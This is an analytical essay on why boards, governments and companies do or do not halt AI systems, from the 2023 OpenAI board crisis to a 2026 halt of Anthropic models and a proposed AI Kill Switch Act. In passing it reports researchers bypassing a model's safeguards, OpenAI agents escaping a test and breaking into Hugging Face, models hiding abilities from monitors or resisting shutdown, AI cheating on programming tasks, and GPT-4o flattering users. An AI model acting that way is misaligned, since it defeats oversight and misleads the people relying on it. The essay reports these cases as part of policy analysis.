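Most of the evidence came from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, who had supplied nearly all the screenshots. Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several colleagues, but he never discussed this with them and did not think to interview those colleagues himself. One passage concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, although in 2023 he had thought he knew Altman's position on it. He said he had since learned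 "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

This makes the memo a weak basis for such a large decision, but it doesn't make the accusations false. Murati also testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors also had their own experience of Altman. Toner said no single event led to the dismissal, and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman denied being dishonest and told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

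If the accusations were true, the directors had good grounds to act. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He gave no opinion on whether the assumption was correct.

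### From 17 to 22 November

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

The board told Altman of his dismissal around noon on Friday 17 November, a few minutes before it took effect. OpenAI's public announcement (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The board said it expected a "seamless transition". It also removed Brockman as chairman while asking him to stay on as president. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

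By Saturday 18 November, investors were pressing for Altman's return and the directors were discussing it. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. The talks failed, and the directors announced that they stood by their decision to remove Altman. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. At least two other candidates had reportedly turned down the job.

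Early on Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. It also promised jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. Almost all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned.

The most common count of signatories is 745 of about 770 employees, while Field gives more than 750. People were still adding their names during the crisis, so the counts were probably taken at different times. Both put the share at about 97 percent.

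Murati's name was first on the letter, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. According to Piedmont Exedra, he later testified that the instability could have destroyed OpenAI and that changing sides was "a Hail Mary".

The other directors still had a majority after Sutskever reversed his position. With Altman and Brockman off the board, four members remained. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had the legal power to outvote Sutskever, but they gave it up.

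The two sides reached a deal overnight on 21–22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

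### What Microsoft did

Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and thought a director should have called him, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He said he could not get clear reasons from the board afterwards and called its handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

By his own account, Nadella offered the jobs to protect Microsoft. He feared that staff would leave en masse, and he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He also wanted to assure customers that their services would continue. These are ordinary commercial reasons, but the offer removed most of the risk staff faced in threatening to resign, and it gave Altman somewhere to go if the board refused to back down.

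Microsoft also influenced who would replace the directors, although it had no vote. During the negotiations, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept a new line-up. Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". The jury also saw messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors. Bloomberg reported during the crisis that investors had drawn up a list of candidates, including Taylor, who became chairman. None of this proves that Microsoft could veto a candidate, but OpenAI's largest supplier was helping to choose the people who would oversee OpenAI's dealings with it.

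Witnesses disagreed about how much control Microsoft had. During the crisis, Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has children with Musk, took this to mean complete control and found it terrifying. Nadella testified that he was talking about technology, and that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed. His explanation is plausible, but it casts doubt on the board's ability to stop anything, because if Microsoft could continue without OpenAI, the nonprofit's authority did not extend to everything OpenAI had built.

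### Could destroying the company serve its mission?

At one meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and her wording was even more direct.

Toner's reply shocked people, but it follows from OpenAI's purpose. The directors' duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefited humanity, and a company pursuing that aim could become an obstacle to it. Sutskever accepted that destroying OpenAI might serve the mission in "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but said his answer in November 2023 was definitely no.

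The executives' practical argument was stronger than their legal one. If the board had held out and the staff had carried out their threat, most employees would have gone to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. They would probably have resumed the same work at a company that answered to its shareholders, so destroying OpenAI would have ended the nonprofit's control of the research but not the research itself. The directors could have accepted Toner's reasoning about the mission and still concluded that resigning was the lesser harm.

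Murati believed the directors were prepared to hold out. She told Altman in a text that they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want him in charge of artificial general intelligence. Her impression, formed during a hostile negotiation, is weak evidence of what they would have done.

The board also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever opposed the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. He said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

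Sutskever did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic about a merger or Anthropic had approached her. According to news reports at the time, Dario Amodei turned down an approach, but Sutskever remembered Anthropic's leaders as excited. His description of Toner's position is also hard to reconcile with her statement in December 2023 that the board's goal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023). She could have favoured a merger for that reason, but the executives would hardly have described handing the company to a rival as strengthening it.

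### The WilmerHale review and the trial

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI added in its summary of the findings that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The findings on Altman's conduct and the board's discretion are compatible, because a board can be entitled to dismiss someone without being obliged to.

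OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. Zilis testified that this secrecy worried her more than anything else about the crisis. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he was too far removed from the process to judge it. After the review, Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors joined it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

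KTVU's *Live updates* reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI sided with the company because he had sued too late. The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors had been right to dismiss him.

### Did money defeat the board?

One explanation is that those who stood to profit from OpenAI were too powerful for the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who are essential to the company and own a share of its future profits. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, who could do little to harm the company, but had given stakes to researchers and Microsoft, who could bring it to a standstill. The chapter presents its account of what happened as speculation.

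Staff had a lot of money at stake. Altman's dismissal threatened a share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times the $29 billion valuation in the previous sale. Outside investors were withdrawing and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, and it closed in February 2024 at a valuation that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts at $80 billion.

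It is harder to show that people signed the letter because of money. Sutskever, who had a very large stake, said he was not worried about losing it. Others may have trusted Altman, or believed that OpenAI's collapse would harm its mission. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Signing also carried little risk, since those who signed could go to Microsoft if Altman did not return. If he did return, the few who had refused would stand out.

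Resigning would have cost employees much more than signing the letter. Under the Aestas agreement, a typical stake vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest in monthly instalments. An employee who left after two years would have lost half, or $1.5 million of a $3 million stake, unless Microsoft made up the difference or OpenAI's equity had become worthless anyway. Nobody knows how many of the 97 percent of staff who threatened to leave would have done so.

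This explanation does not easily account for the independent directors, who had no equity and still backed down. Money could affect them only indirectly, through what staff and Microsoft might do to the company.

### Or did it fail to explain and prepare?

The other explanation is that the directors might have won if they had given reasons and planned better. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, a serious misjudgement for someone who worked among them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board that had come to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and staff to replace him.

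In their letter, the staff objected to "the process" by which the board had dismissed Altman. According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had not been transparent or followed a process people could trust. But she knew more than most about the board's reasons. On the Sunday night she texted Altman that the directors had explained to her "all the reasons" he could not be chief executive.

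Toner blamed Murati for much of the confusion. She testified that Murati would not tell her team how much her own complaints had influenced the board, and was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board first made the decision look legitimate. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati's public support would have made the decision legitimate.

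The board could have prepared for this problem. It chose a successor who would not defend its decision, and it had nobody ready to replace her. Meanwhile, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing the dismissal as an "evil coup". Altman has claimed that he was ready to accept the decision until others fought back, and in a text to Murati he offered to "just walk away". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI #16*, points to a different account in The New Yorker's investigation, which describes Altman assembling advisers at his house to plan his return. Whichever account is right, staff heard Altman's side over the weekend and very little from the board.

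The directors had a reason for secrecy before they removed Altman on 17 November. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have stopped the discussions, they could not have consulted executives, staff or Microsoft without losing their chance to act. That reason no longer applied after the removal, when they could have published examples or given Nadella a private explanation.

Better reasons for firing Altman might still not have been enough to prevent his return. The memo's main accusations and hours of testimony are now public, and he still runs OpenAI. This is only weak evidence, because explanations matter most while people are still choosing sides, and by 2026 the company had a new board and people had had years to get used to him being back.

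The evidence that the board prepared poorly is stronger than the evidence about employees' motives. It comes from people who took part in the dismissal, and some of it reflects badly on them. Nobody has comparable evidence of why more than 700 employees signed a letter. Poor preparation and financial motives are also compatible explanations. By giving no reasons, the board gave employees who stood to lose money nothing to weigh against their losses, and gave those with no financial motive little reason to disagree with them. A better-prepared board might have divided the staff, but it would still have depended on Microsoft's computers.

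### Which step failed?

The dismissal can be compared with the five steps of a halt.

| Step | What happened in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Noticing a warning | Slow, because the board often lacked information and relied on executives to come forward |
| Judging whether it is real | Hurried, with much of the memo resting on second-hand evidence |
| Deciding | Succeeded, by four votes to none, once the board's membership had changed |
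| Carrying out the decision | Succeeded at first, since Altman lost his post at once, but no successor would defend the decision |
| Making it last | Failed within five days |

The fifth step failed most clearly, but the directors had weakened it earlier. Interviewing more people would have given them better evidence to show the staff and might have shown them how employees would react. A successor who supported the decision could have presented that evidence on the first day.

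The board accused Altman of lacking candour and did not tell anyone that a particular system was about to cause harm, so the crisis does not show how people would respond to an order to stop a dangerous model. Employees might be more willing to accept a halt if the board could show them a failed safety test. They would also lose less from a ten-day halt than from the permanent departure of a chief executive many of them admired, and the board could lift the halt without anyone losing their job.

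In other ways, a halt could be harder. Altman lost his post as soon as four directors signed a document, but they would have needed OpenAI's engineers and Microsoft to switch off a model. If the board had dismissed Altman for refusing to order a halt, it would have needed help from staff who were threatening to leave and from Microsoft, which was offering to hire them.

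## Why governments hesitate to halt a leading AI company

OpenAI's directors gave way because they could not do without the company's staff or Microsoft's computers. A government needs neither to order a halt, and it can punish a company that disobeys. In June 2026, the US government got two of Anthropic's models taken offline within hours. But officials have other reasons to hesitate before ordering a halt.

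### What a halt costs the official

A halt could harm the economy well beyond the company concerned, because so much investment now depends on AI. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government wanted to settle its June dispute with Anthropic quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

Officials also worry about falling behind China. An American order does not stop Chinese developers, whose models may have the same dangerous abilities. When Anthropic investigated the flaw behind the June order, it found that Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as its own model. A halt can also cut allies off from American models. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes an international backlash in June and notes that some people consider supplying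 these models to allied countries essential to beating China.

The government may depend on the model it would have to shut down. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Officials who need six months to replace a model will find it hard to shut it down immediately.

Politicians who regulate AI can expect well-funded opposition. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started with more than $100 million. In November 2025 it chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's bill on frontier AI.

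A halt can also lead to a lawsuit even if the developer obeys it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued within weeks to overturn the June order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

Finally, officials depend on companies for much of their technical evidence. Amazon supplied the warning that led to the June order, and Anthropic built the fix. Anthropic has since promised staff and computing power for the government's tests. This should improve the tests, but it will also make the evaluators more reliant on a company they may need to stop.

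### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted organisations received, but it has stronger safeguards against misuse. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

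On Thursday evening, Amazon called senior officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon was one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers and could lose money from a halt, which probably made its warning more credible.

Officials tried for hours on Friday morning to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but failed. According to the company source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", but did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter imposing export controls. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

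The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it would have to take the models offline for everyone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei realised this and called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, Axios reports.

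### The legal basis

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The government had never used its export control powers in this way. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had treated remote use of software as outside those controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still considered the legal basis plausible, although he wrote before its details were public and thought the facts were unclear.

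Export law let the Commerce Department act quickly through an "is-informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but that assessing models was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

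### Was the danger real?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. It had seen the bypass used to find only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over such a narrow flaw, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

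Later tests supported Anthropic on the technical point. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but outside security experts also told the government that other leading models had the same problem. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared the report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions people would ask when defending their own systems.

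The government's supporters disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously.

The published evidence makes the order look like an overreaction, but the government also ran tests that it has not published, so outsiders can't be sure it was a false alarm. Either way, Anthropic had the authority to halt its model, but when its government asked it to do so, the company kept the model running until it received a legal order.

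### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. According to a US official, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency found the first changes inadequate and asked for more.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because the government wanted those organisations to have it. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

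Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption from the halt continues for users. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell it quickly about serious bypasses, and to work towards a shared standard for judging how dangerous a bypass is, which would have helped when the two sides disagreed on that question in June.

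### The delay to GPT-5.6

The government delayed the public release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, without issuing an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and released the model to the public on 9 July.

Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. An executive order signed in early June 2026 had also set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models before release, but it expressly did not authorise compulsory approval.

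But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Axios quoted one person who called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

OpenAI also had less to lose than Anthropic, because it was holding back a new model and not withdrawing one already in use.

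### Did national security make the halt easier?

Invoking national security removed several of the usual obstacles to a halt. Officials could use a law that worked immediately, and they did not have to publish their evidence. Competition with China is usually an argument against halting, but here it became an argument for it, because one reported concern was that people in China might gain unauthorised access to the model, as Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune.

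The government's relationship with Anthropic was already bad. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes personality clashes and complaints from officials that the company had failed to honour the June executive order. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. An official risks less by halting a model if the president's allies dislike the company that made it.

An administration official gave a less political reason for targeting only Anthropic, saying that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. This may be true of the model's full abilities, but the bypass had not exposed any ability that weaker models lacked, at least in Anthropic's tests.

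The halt still involved several agencies and scores of meetings, and the government restored access in under three weeks. Export controls would also be an awkward way to halt a model that endangered Americans without helping any foreigner, such as one that encouraged users to harm themselves. The June case is good evidence that a government can act quickly against a foreign threat, but much weaker evidence that it would halt a popular model for any other reason.

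### The Pentagon and the supplier's off switch

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company said the label was causing business partners to rethink their contracts, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Anthropic ban*.

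The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable its model or change how the model behaved during a military operation the company disapproved of. Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch for the versions the military ran.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

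The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier could switch off military equipment during a battle. But a developer could now lose government contracts for keeping the ability to halt its models everywhere, and if it gives up that ability, it can no longer stop a model that turns out to be dangerous in military hands. The military could keep its own off switch, but it would have to notice the danger and be willing to stop using a model it relied on.

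### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. Developers' ability to do this had worried the Pentagon, but the bill makes no exception for models used by the military. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

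It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

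- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- people lost control of the system, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

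The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The penalty for disobeying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, which is small for the largest developers. If an order covered all of Anthropic's models, ignoring it for ten days would cost the company at most $200 million in penalties and preserve about $1.85 billion in sales. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and the consequences of defying a judge would probably matter much more to a developer than the penalty.

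The bill's triggers are both too narrow and too broad. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach might not have counted, because it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the testing exception ended when the agents escaped. The bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have counted either, because nobody had shown that it caused harm or a loss of control.

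AI systems often pursue goals that nobody intended, such as cheating on a programming task, so a hostile Secretary could use a literal reading of the definition of losing control to justify acting against almost any large developer. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which gives a court some basis for overturning an abusive one.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen criticise proposals for AI kill switches for leaving it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when this would be justified. Lieu's bill is fairly clear about who would use one, but it does not specify what a company must do to have an order lifted. AI safety groups welcomed the bill when Lieu introduced it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). At the end of November, the bill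 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Two days before it received the June letter, Anthropic called on Congress to let the government block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. By the autumn, the company was circulating a confidential draft bill that would have made it difficult for the government to do so. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

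Under Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would also have to make its case in a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

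The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

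The draft does not require a judge to ask how large the disaster might be, though a sensible judge would. The $1 billion halt in the running example is worthwhile because it could prevent $50 billion of harm. If a court counted only the $1 billion of damage that the draft requires, the halt would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain.

| | June 2026 letter | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
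|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What justifies a halt | A risk to national security | An incident that has already happened | An imminent risk of a major disaster |
| When a court can get involved | After the halt | After the halt | Before the halt |

Critics also objected that evaluators would not need a licence and could compete to offer the easiest tests, and that the draft would override some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law.

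Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, after it lost two models because of a letter that did not explain the danger. But a court hearing takes time, and the draft includes no faster way to halt a model in an emergency. A better compromise would let the government halt a model immediately for a few days and require court approval for any longer halt.

### Europe's powers

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also demand documents and test the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have used them to restrict or withdraw a model in the four months since.

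Four months is too short a time to infer much from this, especially because the Commission can first hold talks with a company and accept binding promises instead. But the Commission also has reasons to hesitate. The leading models are American, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

The maximum fine, 3 percent of yearly turnover, may not force a determined company to comply, because it equals about eleven days' sales. If Europe provided a fifth of those sales, a company that refused to withdraw its models would make enough sales there to equal the fine in about 55 days.

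At the end of March 2023, long before the AI Act applied, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

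The Italian halt did only modest economic damage. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also increased. A national halt is therefore easier to bear than a global one, but also easier to evade.

The Italian authority had some advantages that officials in Washington lack. It was independent of the government, it was enforcing an existing law, and the company it halted was foreign. Its order changed OpenAI's behaviour within a month, although the order concerned privacy and not a risk of disaster.

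### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing's home regulator, was among the last regulators to act when the 737 MAX proved dangerous. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years, if nobody fixed its flight-control software. The FAA warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

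The second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX came on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That day Boeing's chief executive telephoned Trump to say the aircraft was safe, and the FAA said it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded the model on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did. The agency cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site linking the two accidents.

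The FAA already had clear authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, so new powers would not have solved the problem. It waited for evidence that the two crashes had the same cause, while other regulators grounded the plane because two similar crashes of a new aircraft were reason enough. Those regulators also had less to lose, since Boeing was one of America's largest exporters and China, which was among them, was in a trade dispute with the United States.

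The FAA also depended on Boeing for much of its information. It had let Boeing employees do a large part of the safety certification, and the company had not fully explained how powerful the faulty software had become. AI regulators would be in a worse position because they have far less experience testing models than the FAA had testing aircraft.

The 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Its next serious accident came in January 2024, when a panel blew out of the side of a plane in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 similar planes the next day. This halt covered fewer planes and the defect was easier to see, but the agency had also learned how much blame a late halt could bring.

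## When companies did stop their own AI products

AI companies have stopped their own products several times, often without being ordered to. In most cases, they removed one feature or one update after the public had seen the harm. The main exceptions came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic held back models that outsiders could not use.

### Two warnings about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI received two warnings about an update to GPT-4o and acted only on the second. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The first warning came before the launch, when some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated test results were good, and the few users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company considered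 holding the update back based only on the testers' concerns, then launched it.

The trial was a poor check on this problem because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made it more agreeable.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including delusional ones (VentureBeat, 2025). By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days' delay exposed a lot of people.

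OpenAI would have lost very little by holding the update back, since the previous version was still running. A company can therefore fail to halt a product even when it has little to lose, if the only evidence is a few employees' unease. The evidence was stronger by Sunday, so publicity alone does not explain why OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour like this, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and user trials look good.

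### Gemini and Grok

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making any images of people, about three weeks after adding an image generator. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, and it did this even in historical scenes, producing images such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google acted within days of users posting these images. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but it took six months and a new image model. Shares in Google's parent company fell by more than 4 percent on the second trading day after the pause, probably more because of the embarrassment than the pause itself.

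Elon Musk's company xAI has restricted its chatbot Grok after two larger scandals. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI stopped it from replying in text that evening and restored replies within days, after removing the instructions it blamed. The halt did not delay xAI's next model, Grok 4, which the company launched on the night of 9 July.

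The response to the second scandal came more slowly. From late December 2025, X users used Grok to edit photographs of women and children so that they looked undressed or barely dressed. On 9 January 2026, X limited image-making in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked all users from editing images to show real people in revealing clothes, but reporters could still get Grok to make such images afterwards.

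### Waymo and Cruise

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

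Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not cover. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Two were in California, so the voluntary pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continued to carry passengers on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

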